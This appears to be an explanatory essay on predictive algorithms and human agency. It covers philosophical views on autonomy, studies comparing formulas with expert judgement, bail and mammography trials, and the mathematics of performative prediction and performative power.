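# Predictive algorithms and human control: what happens when machines take over deciding, thinking and creating

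## What is the worry about predictive algorithms and control over the future?

A predictive algorithm is a procedure that estimates something unknown from patterns in past data. The unknown may be a future event, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, a trait that nobody can observe directly, or the next word of a sentence. Banks, insurers, hospitals and courts use these algorithms to sort people, and the chatbots that many people use for advice and first drafts are based on the same idea. The worry is that as predictions guide more of what institutions do to people, and more of what people do themselves, people lose some control over their own lives.

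A risk score is the simplest case. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers who earned about as much as a new applicant and, like her, had once missed a payment. If 120 of them failed to repay, a very crude algorithm would give her a risk score of 12 percent. Real scoring systems use many more facts and calculate from the records how much weight to give each one, but her score still depends on how people who resembled her behaved. The score alone doesn't decide whether she gets the loan, because the lender also has to pick a cut-off. If it refuses everyone above 10 percent, she is turned down, although 880 of the 1,000 people like her repaid in full.

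Similarly, a language model computes a probability for every word (or, often, piece of a word) that could come next in a text. After "The bank refused her a", it might give "loan" 70 percent, "mortgage" 15 percent, and "giraffe" almost zero. The program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Developers train the model on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Usually they then train it further to favour answers that people rate highly.

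After that last step, the word "prediction" fits a little less well, because a new conversation has no true next word, whereas there is a fact about whether the borrower repaid. It still counts as prediction because the model estimates what belongs in a gap from past texts and ratings.

Helga Nowotny, a scholar of science and technology and a former president of the European Research Council, described the worry as a paradox in *In AI We Trust* (2021). People use AI to gain control over an uncertain future, but its power to "make us act in the ways it predicts" reduces their agency over it.

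Nowotny argues that predictive algorithms gain power over the future because people believe them. Algorithms earned their reputation in well-defined domains such as chess, Go and protein folding, and people then extend the same trust to predictions about social behaviour, which is less regular. The mathematics makes these predictions seem objective, and even experts often cannot follow how the algorithms work. The predictions also concern individuals, whereas older statistics described groups. In *On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms*, an overview of her book, Nowotny borrows Elena Esposito's comparison with an oracle, which also told a particular person their destiny. A person who learns of a raised risk of some disease forgets that the figure is a probability, comes to expect the disease, and starts to live accordingly. By adapting to what they expect, people can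 turn a possibility into a fact, a theme that the philosopher Carissa Véliz also takes up in *Prophecy*.

Nowotny thinks predictive algorithms could also weaken the belief that people can shape the future. For most of history, people believed that God, the gods or destiny had fixed it, and they came to see it as partly theirs to shape only in the last few centuries. Algorithms extrapolate from the past, so a society that arranges itself around them could drift back towards the older view, into what her book *In AI We Trust* calls "a closed and deterministic world run by efficient prediction machines". Noreen Herzfeld, who quotes this phrase in a review of the book, finds the remedy vague. Nowotny wants AI research to embrace ambiguity and draw on the humanities, and Herzfeld asks how a program could embrace ambiguity and stay useful, and whose cultural heritage it should draw on.

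The paradox applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. A forecast of rain does not affect the weather, and a traveller who packs an umbrella because of it gains some control and loses none. Even when a prediction changes what people do, the change can prevent the predicted outcome. A patient told that she has a high risk of diabetes may change her diet and never fall ill. People lose agency when they treat an estimate as certain, but Nowotny's two short essays on the book do not try to measure how often they do so. They can also lose control without believing a prediction, as when a borrower is refused a loan because of a score she thinks is nonsense.

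### Agency, autonomy and control

People writing about technology often use these words interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines agency, in the broadest sense, as the exercise of a capacity to act. In debates about algorithms, the word means a person's capacity to form aims and act on them with effect.

Autonomy means governing one's choices by one's own values and reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether people's desires are their own, from freedom, which concerns whether they can act on those desires. A person can also lack autonomy in only one part of life. Some addicted smokers, for example, are helpless about cigarettes but run the rest of their lives well.

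A person controls an outcome to the extent that it depends on what they choose, so that a different choice would have brought a different result. In *Autonomy and Options*, the philosopher Steven Wall imagines someone who has almost no significant options but happens to lead just the life they want. Wall concludes that this person lacks control over their life. A listener would be in the same position for an evening if a music service with no skip button always played what they would have picked. That seems harmless, but it means users' satisfaction is poor evidence that they are in control.

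Philosophers disagree about what makes a choice autonomous. On Harry Frankfurt's account, a desire is a person's own if, on reflection, they want it to move them and stand behind it wholeheartedly. By this test, the desire to keep scrolling through videos is not someone's own if they wish they didn't have it. But the reflection may be no more the person's own than the desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses a hypnotist who implants both a desire and the endorsement of it, and Thomas Hill's "Deferential Wife", who ranks her husband's wishes above her own and feels no conflict about it. To address this, John Christman argues that a desire is authentic only if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on how they came to have it. Critics reply that some norms are so deeply internalized that a person would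 feel no alienation even then.

Other philosophers focus on what a person can actually do. Joseph Raz describes a man who has fallen into a pit, and a woman on a desert island whom a wild animal hounds day after day. Both may have settled values that they fully endorse, but neither can lead a life on their own terms because they have no worthwhile options. Raz therefore holds that autonomy requires an adequate range of options, as well as suitable mental abilities and independence, as summarized in Davradou and Wood's *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (2000). Marina Oshana goes further and requires real power over the important affairs of one's life, so even a contented serf has little autonomy. The drawback of such views is that they imply some people who endorse their lives do not govern them. More options are also not always better, because, as Wall points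 out, some entice people away from plans they care about.

The two approaches identify different harms. The refused borrower loses options but keeps her values. A viewer may have a million videos to choose from, but if a recommendation system has formed his tastes, it is unclear whether his choices are still his own.

### The 2023 expert canvass

*The Future of Human Agency* (February 2023) reports a canvass of technologists, academics and activists by Pew Research Center and Elon University's Imagining the Internet Center. The question was whether, by 2035, AI-powered machines and systems would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 who responded, 56 percent chose no and 44 percent chose yes. They answered between 29 June and 8 August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so the results are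 now dated.

Christopher Savage, a lawyer in Washington, was pessimistic. He told Pew Research Center that a well-deployed system could in theory help people decide in their own interest, but he suspected that most systems would come from organizations that stand to gain from steering them. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, saw little to fear. He argued that technology has always been a tool under human control, that automated decisions will on average be more accurate than human ones, and that people will mostly be able to override them. He also argued that a company whose system fails to improve lives will find no buyers.

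Atkinson's market argument works best where the user is also the customer. In credit scoring, the bank buys the score, so the applicant can't take her business away from the score's provider. This is close to Savage's point, but it leaves open whether the automated decision is the more accurate one.

The split deserves little weight. The organizers emailed more than 10,000 people, let them pass the link on, and counted whoever chose to answer. Pew Research Center states that the results cannot be generalized beyond the respondents, and 73 percent of those who gave a location were in North America. Respondents had no middle option. The centre describes those who answered yes as people who "hope or expect" the better outcome, so the yes group may include people who hoped for that outcome without expecting it.

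The question was also ambiguous. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on digital technology who took part, noted in his separately posted answer, *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), that it could mean whether such technology could exist, whether some of it will, or whether most technology will be like that. He thought that it will exist and that people may well not use it.

### Four ways of losing control

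Respondents who voted the same way often had quite different losses in mind. At least four are worth separating, because evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

An institution may use a prediction about a person to make a decision about them. Nowotny lists American courts, insurers, health systems, unemployment offices and schools among the bodies that sort people in this way. The person being decided about, the decision subject, need not believe the prediction or even know of it. Downes gives the example of a credit agency deciding, without the buyer, whether they may buy a large item on credit. This kind of powerlessness is far older than computers. A bank manager could always refuse credit, and many respondents told Pew Research Center that rulers, priests and bureaucrats have made other people's decisions throughout history. So it is fair to compare algorithms with the manager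 on how much the decision subject can do to find out the grounds for a decision, dispute them or change the result.

People may also defer to a prediction when nobody makes them, as when a driver follows the suggested route or a doctor accepts the suggested diagnosis. This is often sensible, and if the prediction is better than the person's own judgement, following it serves their aims and increases their agency. It becomes a problem when people stop checking and accept the machine's mistakes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A right to override does little to protect people who don't use it. Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science, told Pew Research Center that people can override a search engine's defaults but mostly don't.

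A third possibility is that the prediction shapes what a person wants or makes. A recommendation system predicts which video will hold a viewer, shows it, records that he watched, and uses the record for its next prediction. Gary Grossman of the public relations firm Edelman warned Pew Research Center that such a loop "turns us into people we did not consciously intend to be". Jamais Cascio, a futurist, described a subtler version in which people choose freely from options that the system has already narrowed. He thought the harm could be minor so long as people can plainly see that they may choose something else. Something similar can happen to a writer who accepts one suggested sentence after another and ends up with an essay she would not have written. This influence is harder to detect than deference, since the person may well be happy with the result. It is also harder to condemn, because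 parents, teachers and friends shape people's tastes too, and nobody counts all of that as a loss of autonomy. Christman's test offers at least one way to judge such cases, by whether the viewer would mind if he saw how he came to like what he likes.

Handing decisions to algorithms may change society when many people do it, even if each case is harmless on its own. If one employer's screening program rejects an applicant, she can apply to another. If every employer in her trade buys the same program, she can't get a job in that trade, although no single employer has treated her any worse than before. People can also have control in their private lives but not in public life. Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a communication scholar, predicted to Pew Research Center that people will choose personal AI assistants to match their own values while AI systems run public policy without them, and that people will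 be glad of it.

Marcus Foth, a professor of informatics, told Pew Research Center that, given the state of the planet, it would be good if the humans now in control no longer were by 2035. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University expected people to argue over which humans are in control and whether anyone will hold them accountable for failures. Claims about control over the future are the hardest of the four kinds to test. Researchers can give an algorithm's advice to one group of people and withhold it from another, but they can't compare a whole society with one that delegated nothing to algorithms.

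## When do machine predictions beat human judgement?

Social scientists were comparing human and mechanical prediction long before they had computers. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of men paroled from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job, and counted one point for each favourable fact. As Recht recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), only one of the 68 men with 16 points or more committed another crime, but 19 of the 25 with fewer than five points did. Two prison psychiatrists who assessed the men did about as well as the tally at predicting who would stay out of trouble. When they predicted that a man would fail, one was right 30 percent of the time and the other 51 percent. Predictions of failure based on the tally were also right 51 percent of the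 time, and they covered every man, whereas the psychiatrists left many cases undecided.

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 studies comparing human judgement with formulas. By clinical prediction he meant a person weighing the facts in their head, and by statistical prediction a formula or table built from past cases. He asked which is right more often when both have the same facts and there are only a few possible outcomes. The formula did at least as well in every study, after later critics corrected one that Meehl had scored in the clinicians' favour. In one study, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades after interviewing each student and reading a thick file. An equation that used only an aptitude score and high school grades matched them for women and beat them for men.

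Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). They treated a gap as decisive if it was about as large as the one between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level, and 8, with nothing obvious in common, favoured the clinician. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and their training and experience made little difference. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average.

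In nearly half of the studies, neither formulas nor experts did clearly better, so saying that formulas beat experts is a slight exaggeration. But a formula usually costs less than a psychiatrist, so similar performance is still an argument for using the formula.

### Why simple formulas win

An equation that imitates a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person, because people are inconsistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used a personality test to sort patients into psychotic and neurotic. He fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings, so it also copied the clinician's mistakes about how much weight to give each part of the test. Every equation still diagnosed the patients more accurately than the clinician it imitated. Grove and Meehl explain that the equations applied the same weights to every patient, and the clinicians did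 not.

The weights matter surprisingly little. Robyn Dawes argued in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) that even formulas that weight every factor equally predict numerical results better than clinical intuition does. Burgess's tally was one such formula.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this inconsistency "noise", which their 2021 book of that name defines as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. It may arise between people, as when one judge is harsher than another, or within one person, who decides differently when tired or in a bad mood. At an insurance company they studied, the prices two underwriters set for the same case typically differed by 55 percent.

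Noise is different from bias, which is error in a consistent direction, and the average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Suppose the right premium is $100, and one underwriter quotes $80 and another $120. Their average is right, so together they have no bias, but their mean squared error is 400. A formula that always quotes $110 is biased, but its squared error is only 100. Fatigue doesn't affect a formula, and it gives the same answer to the same facts every time.

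Recht argues that statistics wins almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions on average. Say a forecaster gives a probability *p*, and the outcome *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A common penalty, the Brier score, is (*p* − *y*)². In a group of people with identical records, a share *q* of whom experience the event, a forecaster who gives them all the same *p* has an average penalty of

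*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For the 1,000 borrowers of whom 120 failed to repay, a forecast of 12 percent costs 0.106 per person, a forecast of zero costs 0.12, and a forecast of 30 percent costs 0.138. The best anyone can do with those records alone is to state the group's rate, and looking up past rates is what statistical methods do. This assumes that the future resembles the past. It also assumes that the forecaster has no other information.

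Meehl gives the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on most Fridays but has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would overrule a formula that predicted he would go this Friday. Clinicians often say that their patients present many such exceptions. Grove and Meehl reply that clinicians and formulas score the same where they agree, so clinicians would be more accurate overall if they were usually right when they disagreed. The studies show that they aren't more accurate. A broken leg is also an unusually good reason to overrule a formula, because both the injury and its effect are certain. Grove and Meehl concede that a few well-founded exceptions could be hidden among many careless ones, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had checked.

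Recht's deeper complaint is that a person facing a decision cares about their own case, not the average. Grove and Meehl also answered this, with the example of a dictator who makes a prisoner play Russian roulette once, using either a revolver with one bullet or a revolver with five. The prisoner would be mad not to choose the revolver with one bullet, even though there will be no further rounds to average over.

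### The New York bail study

American judges decide every day whether an arrested person should wait for trial at home or in jail. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan has said that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge varies from day to day. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which he wrote with Jon Kleinberg and three others, is the best-known attempt to measure how much an algorithm could help.

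Kleinberg and colleagues used records of several hundred thousand defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required the city's judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, which made the goal unusually clear. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this from the defendant's age, current charge and past record, and tested it on cases not used in training. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants the algorithm ranked as riskiest, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear.

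Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so when an algorithm recommends releasing someone the judge detained, there is no outcome to check it against. Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail until the share jailed matched that of the strict judges. Because all these defendants had in fact been released, their outcomes were on record. The algorithm's choices would have prevented more missed court dates than the strict judges' choices did.

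Their headline estimates are larger but less certain. With the same number of people in jail, using the algorithm could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent. Alternatively, it could have cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in failures to appear. These figures come from a simulation that replaced all the judges' decisions, and they depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. If judges jailed some people because of real warning signs that were not in the file, the true gains would be smaller.

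### Mammograms and forecasts in 2026

Outcomes are easier to establish in medicine, where researchers can assign patients at random. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, two radiologists read each mammogram for half the women, which is the standard method. For the other half, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, software sorted the scans by risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. In the full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the standard group, without more false alarms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that the software reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

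Some tumours would never have caused harm, so detecting more cancers does not necessarily benefit patients. A better measure is the number of cancers that appear between screenings, because these were either missed by the readers or grew quickly. They were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore provides strong evidence that AI-supported reading is no worse and takes much less work, but weaker evidence that it spares women dangerous cancers. It also tested only radiologists using AI, so it does not show how well AI would perform alone.

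*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's AI system on its own, using 115,973 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. Of the cancers that came to light over 39 months, the system caught 54.1 percent and the first human reader caught 43.7 percent, though the system gave slightly more false alarms. When the researchers then ran it on new patients at 12 sites, they had to reset its threshold because the new scans differed too much from the old ones.

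Forecasting world events looks much less promising for machines, since there is no table of past cases for a question such as how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter. Language models can still read the news and estimate a probability, and they have improved quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares bots with professional forecasters, and the professionals were well ahead in the results it published in June and October 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot placed 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone. The bot was near the top of the whole field, but in the bottom half of the 54 forecasters who had answered most of the questions.

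In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a much smaller gap between people and machines on a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objected that forecasters see the market's price on questions taken from prediction markets, and that none of the 527 tested had reliably beaten it, so a program that copied the price would have done as well as any of them. The objection is good for those questions, but it applies to superforecasters as much as to machines.

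### Predicting how a life will go

The better predictor may still be a poor one. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used data on more than 4,000 American families to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and how much material hardship it suffered. The data included nearly 13,000 variables gathered between the child's birth and age nine.

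Salganik and colleagues scored the entries by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. They were only slightly more accurate than a simple model using four variables that a sociologist might have picked in advance.

The teams may have had too few families to learn from, or the survey may have missed what mattered. Ian Lundberg, Salganik and others later interviewed 40 of the families and concluded in 2024 that unpredictability should be expected in many tasks like this one, even with large datasets and complex algorithms. Some of what decides a teenager's grades happens after the child is nine. Larger datasets do help with certain outcomes. In 2024, Germans Savcisens and colleagues used the health and work records of Denmark's whole population to train a model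 called life2vec, which was better than earlier methods at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Health records can show signs of illness long before a death, and there may be no comparable early signs of an eviction.

The challenge included no human judges, so its results do not contradict Meehl. A formula can predict evictions more accurately than every expert and still be wrong about most of the families it flags.

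### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that by default, institutions should not use such predictions. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight important ones, including systems for bail, hiring, lending and child protection. They found at least partial evidence for each of their seven objections in all eight systems.

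Wang and colleagues' most basic objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. In a separate paper, Kleinberg and colleagues had compared some policy choices to deciding whether to take an umbrella, where you only need to know whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues found no real case like this. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if she is leaving because her family is moving, extra tutoring won't keep her. A court that predicts a missed hearing could jail the defendant, or it could help him get there. The decision may also change the outcome, for example if high bail makes a person more likely to reoffend.

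Several objections concern accuracy. Institutions often can't measure what they care about, so they predict a substitute, such as arrests in place of crimes. They also use algorithms on people unlike those in the training data. In some places that adopted one American bail tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build it, so its risk thresholds led courts to detain too many people. Outside checks may also find that a tool is less accurate than its developer claims. Epic, a health software company, claimed that 76 to 83 percent of the time, its sepsis warning tool would rank a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't. Independent researchers measured 63 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

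People also adapt to the rules used to make decisions about them. A proposal to give kidneys to the patients who would live longest with them failed partly because it rewarded patients whose kidneys stopped working at a young age. Unequal error rates are even harder to remove. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that gives accurate probabilities for both will generally flag a larger share of the people who would not reoffend in one group than in the other. Wang and colleagues argue that a proper appeals process would use up much of the money that automation saves.

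They conclude that developers should have to show that a system avoids these problems before anyone uses it. Instead of prediction, they suggest published eligibility rules, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

Wang and colleagues call much of their evidence partial or circumstantial, sometimes because a company discloses little and sometimes because they reasoned from a similar system. More importantly, they mostly compare algorithms with their developers' promises, while an institution has to compare them with whatever it would otherwise do. A parole board, like an algorithm, can't see undetected crimes and meets new kinds of prisoner. Recht, who shares many of their worries, points out that Burgess wanted his tally to make parole more liberal and less political.

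One piece of their evidence has since weakened. They cite an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, in which people with little knowledge of criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets, and the gap was especially wide when participants did not learn after each answer whether they had been right, feedback that real judges rarely get.

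The objection about decisions would hold even if the predictions were perfect. It also applies to much of the evidence in favour of algorithms, since Meehl and Grove measured how often predictions were correct, not whether people's lives improved. The Swedish trial provides stronger evidence on this point because Gommers and colleagues compared two ways of running a screening programme and could see what happened to the women in each.

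### Does a better judge give people more control?

A woman who wants any tumour found early can't read her own mammogram, but she is more likely to get that result if she picks the clinic that misses fewer cancers. Delegating the judgement therefore gives her more control over her health. Grove and Meehl make a moral version of this argument against colleagues who found formulas dehumanizing. They argue that caring about someone means wanting what is good for them, so a practitioner who prefers a less accurate method because it feels warmer is using the patient for the practitioner's own comfort.

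The argument assumes that the algorithm predicts something the person wants to know, and that the person, or someone acting for them, decides how to act on the prediction. Both are true of the woman at the clinic. In the bail court, however, the algorithm serves the court's goal of getting defendants to their hearings, and the judge decides. Better predictions give the court more control. With them, a low-risk defendant whom a harsh judge would have jailed may go free, but she has no more say in the decision than before.

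The goal can differ even when the system appears to serve the person it assesses. Wang and colleagues describe ImpactPro, which health providers use to choose patients for a programme of extra care. It is meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicts how much each patient's care will cost. Patients who have trouble getting treatment cost less, however ill they are, so providers using a more accurate forecast of costs could pass them over more reliably.

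## How can a prediction bring about what it predicts?

A prediction can change the outcome when people act on it. The studies that compared formulas with experts mostly assumed that forecasts would not affect outcomes, which is a safe assumption for a mammogram already in an archive. But a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can lead all its depositors to withdraw their money at once, causing it to fail. The sociologist Robert Merton gave such predictions their usual name in a 1948 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. A prediction can also defeat itself. If a navigation app tells thousands of drivers leaving a concert that a back road is clear, they take it and it jams.

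Researchers call both kinds performative predictions, meaning predictions that change the outcome they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where it describes an utterance that performs an action. Saying "I apologize," for example, makes an apology rather than describing one.

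Nowotny's paradox depends on people believing predictions, but a prediction can change an outcome even if nobody believes it. If a borrower's score indicates that she is likely to default, a bank may charge her more interest, and the larger payments make default more likely whatever she thinks of the score. People may also change the facts that a model uses. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. The student may be no better prepared, and the number of books becomes a less accurate predictor of success.

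### Can a public forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would alter the activity it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can allow for its own effect. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives a simple version of the argument. If a forecaster announces that an event has probability *q*, the announcement changes the event's probability to *R*(*q*), and the forecast is right if *q* = *R*(*q*). Plotted in a square, *R* is a line from the left edge to the right edge. If the line has no breaks, it must meet the square's rising diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast is right.

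A forecast can be accurate even when people react to it in ways that make the predicted event less likely. Suppose an app announces that the chance of a jam on the back road is *q*, and the real chance is then 0.9 − 0.8*q*, because drivers avoid the road when the app warns them. If the app announces 90 percent, the real chance is 18 percent, and if it announces 10 percent, the real chance is 82 percent. But if it announces 50 percent, the forecast is accurate, because the real chance is also 50 percent.

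The pencil argument fails if *R* jumps, as it often does in practice, for example when a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a case in which the true probability is always one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50 percent, and one point below it for higher forecasts, so no single forecast is right. However, a forecaster who picks at random between 50 percent and slightly more will be right on average. Perdomo proves that, however people respond, an algorithm can always find forecasts, random ones if necessary, that are as close to calibrated as anyone likes. Calibrated means that, for example, about 20 percent of the cases given a 20 percent chance happen.

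So Morgenstern was wrong, at least in this sense, that public forecasts can't be accurate, though an accurate forecast may not be a good one.

### The lender's score

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues brought these ideas into machine learning, whose standard theory assumes that a model has no effect on the data. Their account starts with a distribution map, *D*(θ), where θ stands for the model's settings and *D*(θ) is the pattern of facts and outcomes in the population once an institution uses the model with those settings. If predictions change nothing, *D*(θ) is the same for every θ.

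Machine learning researchers call a model's average error its risk. The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(θ))

The first θ is the model that makes the predictions, and the second θ is the model that shaped the outcomes. In performative risk, both are the same model.

A hypothetical lender announces a default risk *q* for each of two groups and charges more interest when *q* is higher. The true chance of default is 0.1 + 0.5*q* in group A and 0.4 + 0.5*q* in group B. The model's only settings are the two scores.

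Before the lender used scores, 10 percent of group A defaulted, so the lender first announces a score of 0.10. The extra interest raises defaults to 15 percent. The lender sees that its score is too low, retrains the model on the new records, and announces 0.15, after which 17.5 percent default. With further retraining, the score rises to 0.175 and continues towards 0.20. In group B, it rises from 0.40 to 0.60 to 0.70 and continues towards 0.80.

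At 0.20 and 0.80 the scores match what happens, and retraining no longer changes them. Perdomo and his colleagues call such a model performatively stable. A stable model θₛ satisfies

Risk(θₛ, *D*(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(θ, *D*(θₛ)) for every θ

or in words, no other model would have had a lower error on the data that the stable model produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

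The lender's scores themselves cause half of the risk in each group, since only 10 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B would default if the lender announced a risk of zero. An auditor would still find the scores perfectly calibrated. Perdomo writes that someone looking at data like these might conclude that the model is "just a great predictor".

Retraining does not always lead to a stable score. The theorem in the 2020 paper requires an error measure that is suitably curved and smooth, and a population that does not respond too strongly to changes in the model. For the lender's score to stabilize, adding one percentage point to it must raise the default rate by less than one point. Here it raises the rate by half a point, so each round of retraining halves the distance to the stable score. If it raised the rate by more than a point, retraining would move the score further from the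 stable value.

### The most accurate score

A stable model has the lowest error on the data it produced, but a different model would have produced different data. A performatively optimal model θₒ takes this into account:

Risk(θₒ, *D*(θₒ)) ≤ Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) for every θ

Each model is now judged on the outcomes that it would itself bring about, and the optimal one has the lowest error.

If a share *r* of a group defaults, the average Brier score of a forecast *q* is *r* − 2*rq* + *q*². If *r* were fixed, the lender would do best to announce *r* itself, but here *r* depends on *q*. For group A, substituting 0.1 + 0.5*q* for *r* cancels the squared terms and leaves a performative risk of 0.1 + 0.3*q*. The same steps give 0.4 − 0.3*q* for group B.

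In group A, the error therefore rises with the score, so the lender minimizes it by announcing 0. In group B, the error falls as the score rises, so the lender minimizes it by announcing 1.

| Scores announced | Defaults in A | Squared error in A | Defaults in B | Squared error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both groups | 10% | 0.10 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Stable: 0.20 in A, 0.80 in B | 20% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.16 |
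| Optimal: 0 in A, 1 in B | 10% | 0.10 | 90% | 0.10 |

Outcomes are easiest to predict when nearly everyone does the same thing. The optimal scores therefore push each group towards the extreme it is already closer to, so group A gets cheap loans and group B gets ruinous ones. These scores are no longer calibrated, because the lender predicts certain default for group B, though 10 percent of its members will repay.

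A real lender wants profit, and would hardly drive its customers to default just to reduce its squared error. The best model depends on what the institution is trying to minimize. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that the error measure can be chosen to encourage good outcomes as well as accurate predictions. A lender that only wanted to prevent defaults would announce 0 to both groups, and its score for group B would be the least accurate in the table.

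Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the same framework to separate two ways of becoming a better predictor. An institution can learn, which means fitting the data it already has, or it can steer, which means changing the data. If φ is the model now in use and θ is its replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error on today's population, and the bracket is the change in that error once the population has responded. Suppose the lender raises group B's score from the stable 0.80 to 1. On today's borrowers, the error rises from 0.16 to 0.20. But the higher interest rate causes more defaults, which lowers the error from 0.20 to 0.10, so all of the improvement over 0.16 comes from steering.

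### How much can a company steer people?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of a firm's ability to do this. They take a set *F* of changes that the firm could make to its algorithm and a group *U* of people who deal with it. Each person *u* has some data *z*(*u*), such as how long they spend watching a certain kind of video, and *z*ᶠ(*u*) is what those data would be if the firm made change *f*. Performative power is

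*P* = max over *f* in *F* of the average over *u* in *U* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*ᶠ(*u*))]

where "dist" is the distance between the two and E is the expected value. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, the smallest number that none of the averages exceeds.) In words, it is how far the firm could move people, on average, with the most powerful change available to it. If the lender is using its stable scores, it could change either group's default rate by at most 40 percentage points, so by that measure its performative power is 0.4.

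Hardt and colleagues show that a firm with little performative power has almost no way to improve its predictions except by learning. In their economic model, a monopoly has the most power, particularly if it can tailor its decisions to each user. A firm has less power when people have other options, and none when a competitor offers a perfect substitute. In the lending example, a borrower won't accept a punishing rate if another lender offers her the same loan at a fair one, but the other lender doesn't help her if it buys the same score.

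An investigator can use the measure without knowing how the algorithm works or what the firm wants, simply by changing something and seeing what people do. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) did this for online search. A search engine ranks pages partly by predicting what the user wants, and the order may then affect what the user picks. The study used a browser extension that rearranged the results before the page appeared, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. More than 80 people used it in their everyday browsing for five months, and it recorded about 57,000 searches.

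When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, clicks on it fell by 42 percent. Moving it down two places cut clicks by more than half. When the extension combined a lower position with advertisements or shopping boxes, clicks fell by 66 percent. This last figure is relevant to the Google Shopping case, in which the European Commission decided in 2017 that Google had favoured its own shopping comparison service in its search results. The effect on Bing seemed even larger, but participants used Bing too little for a precise estimate.

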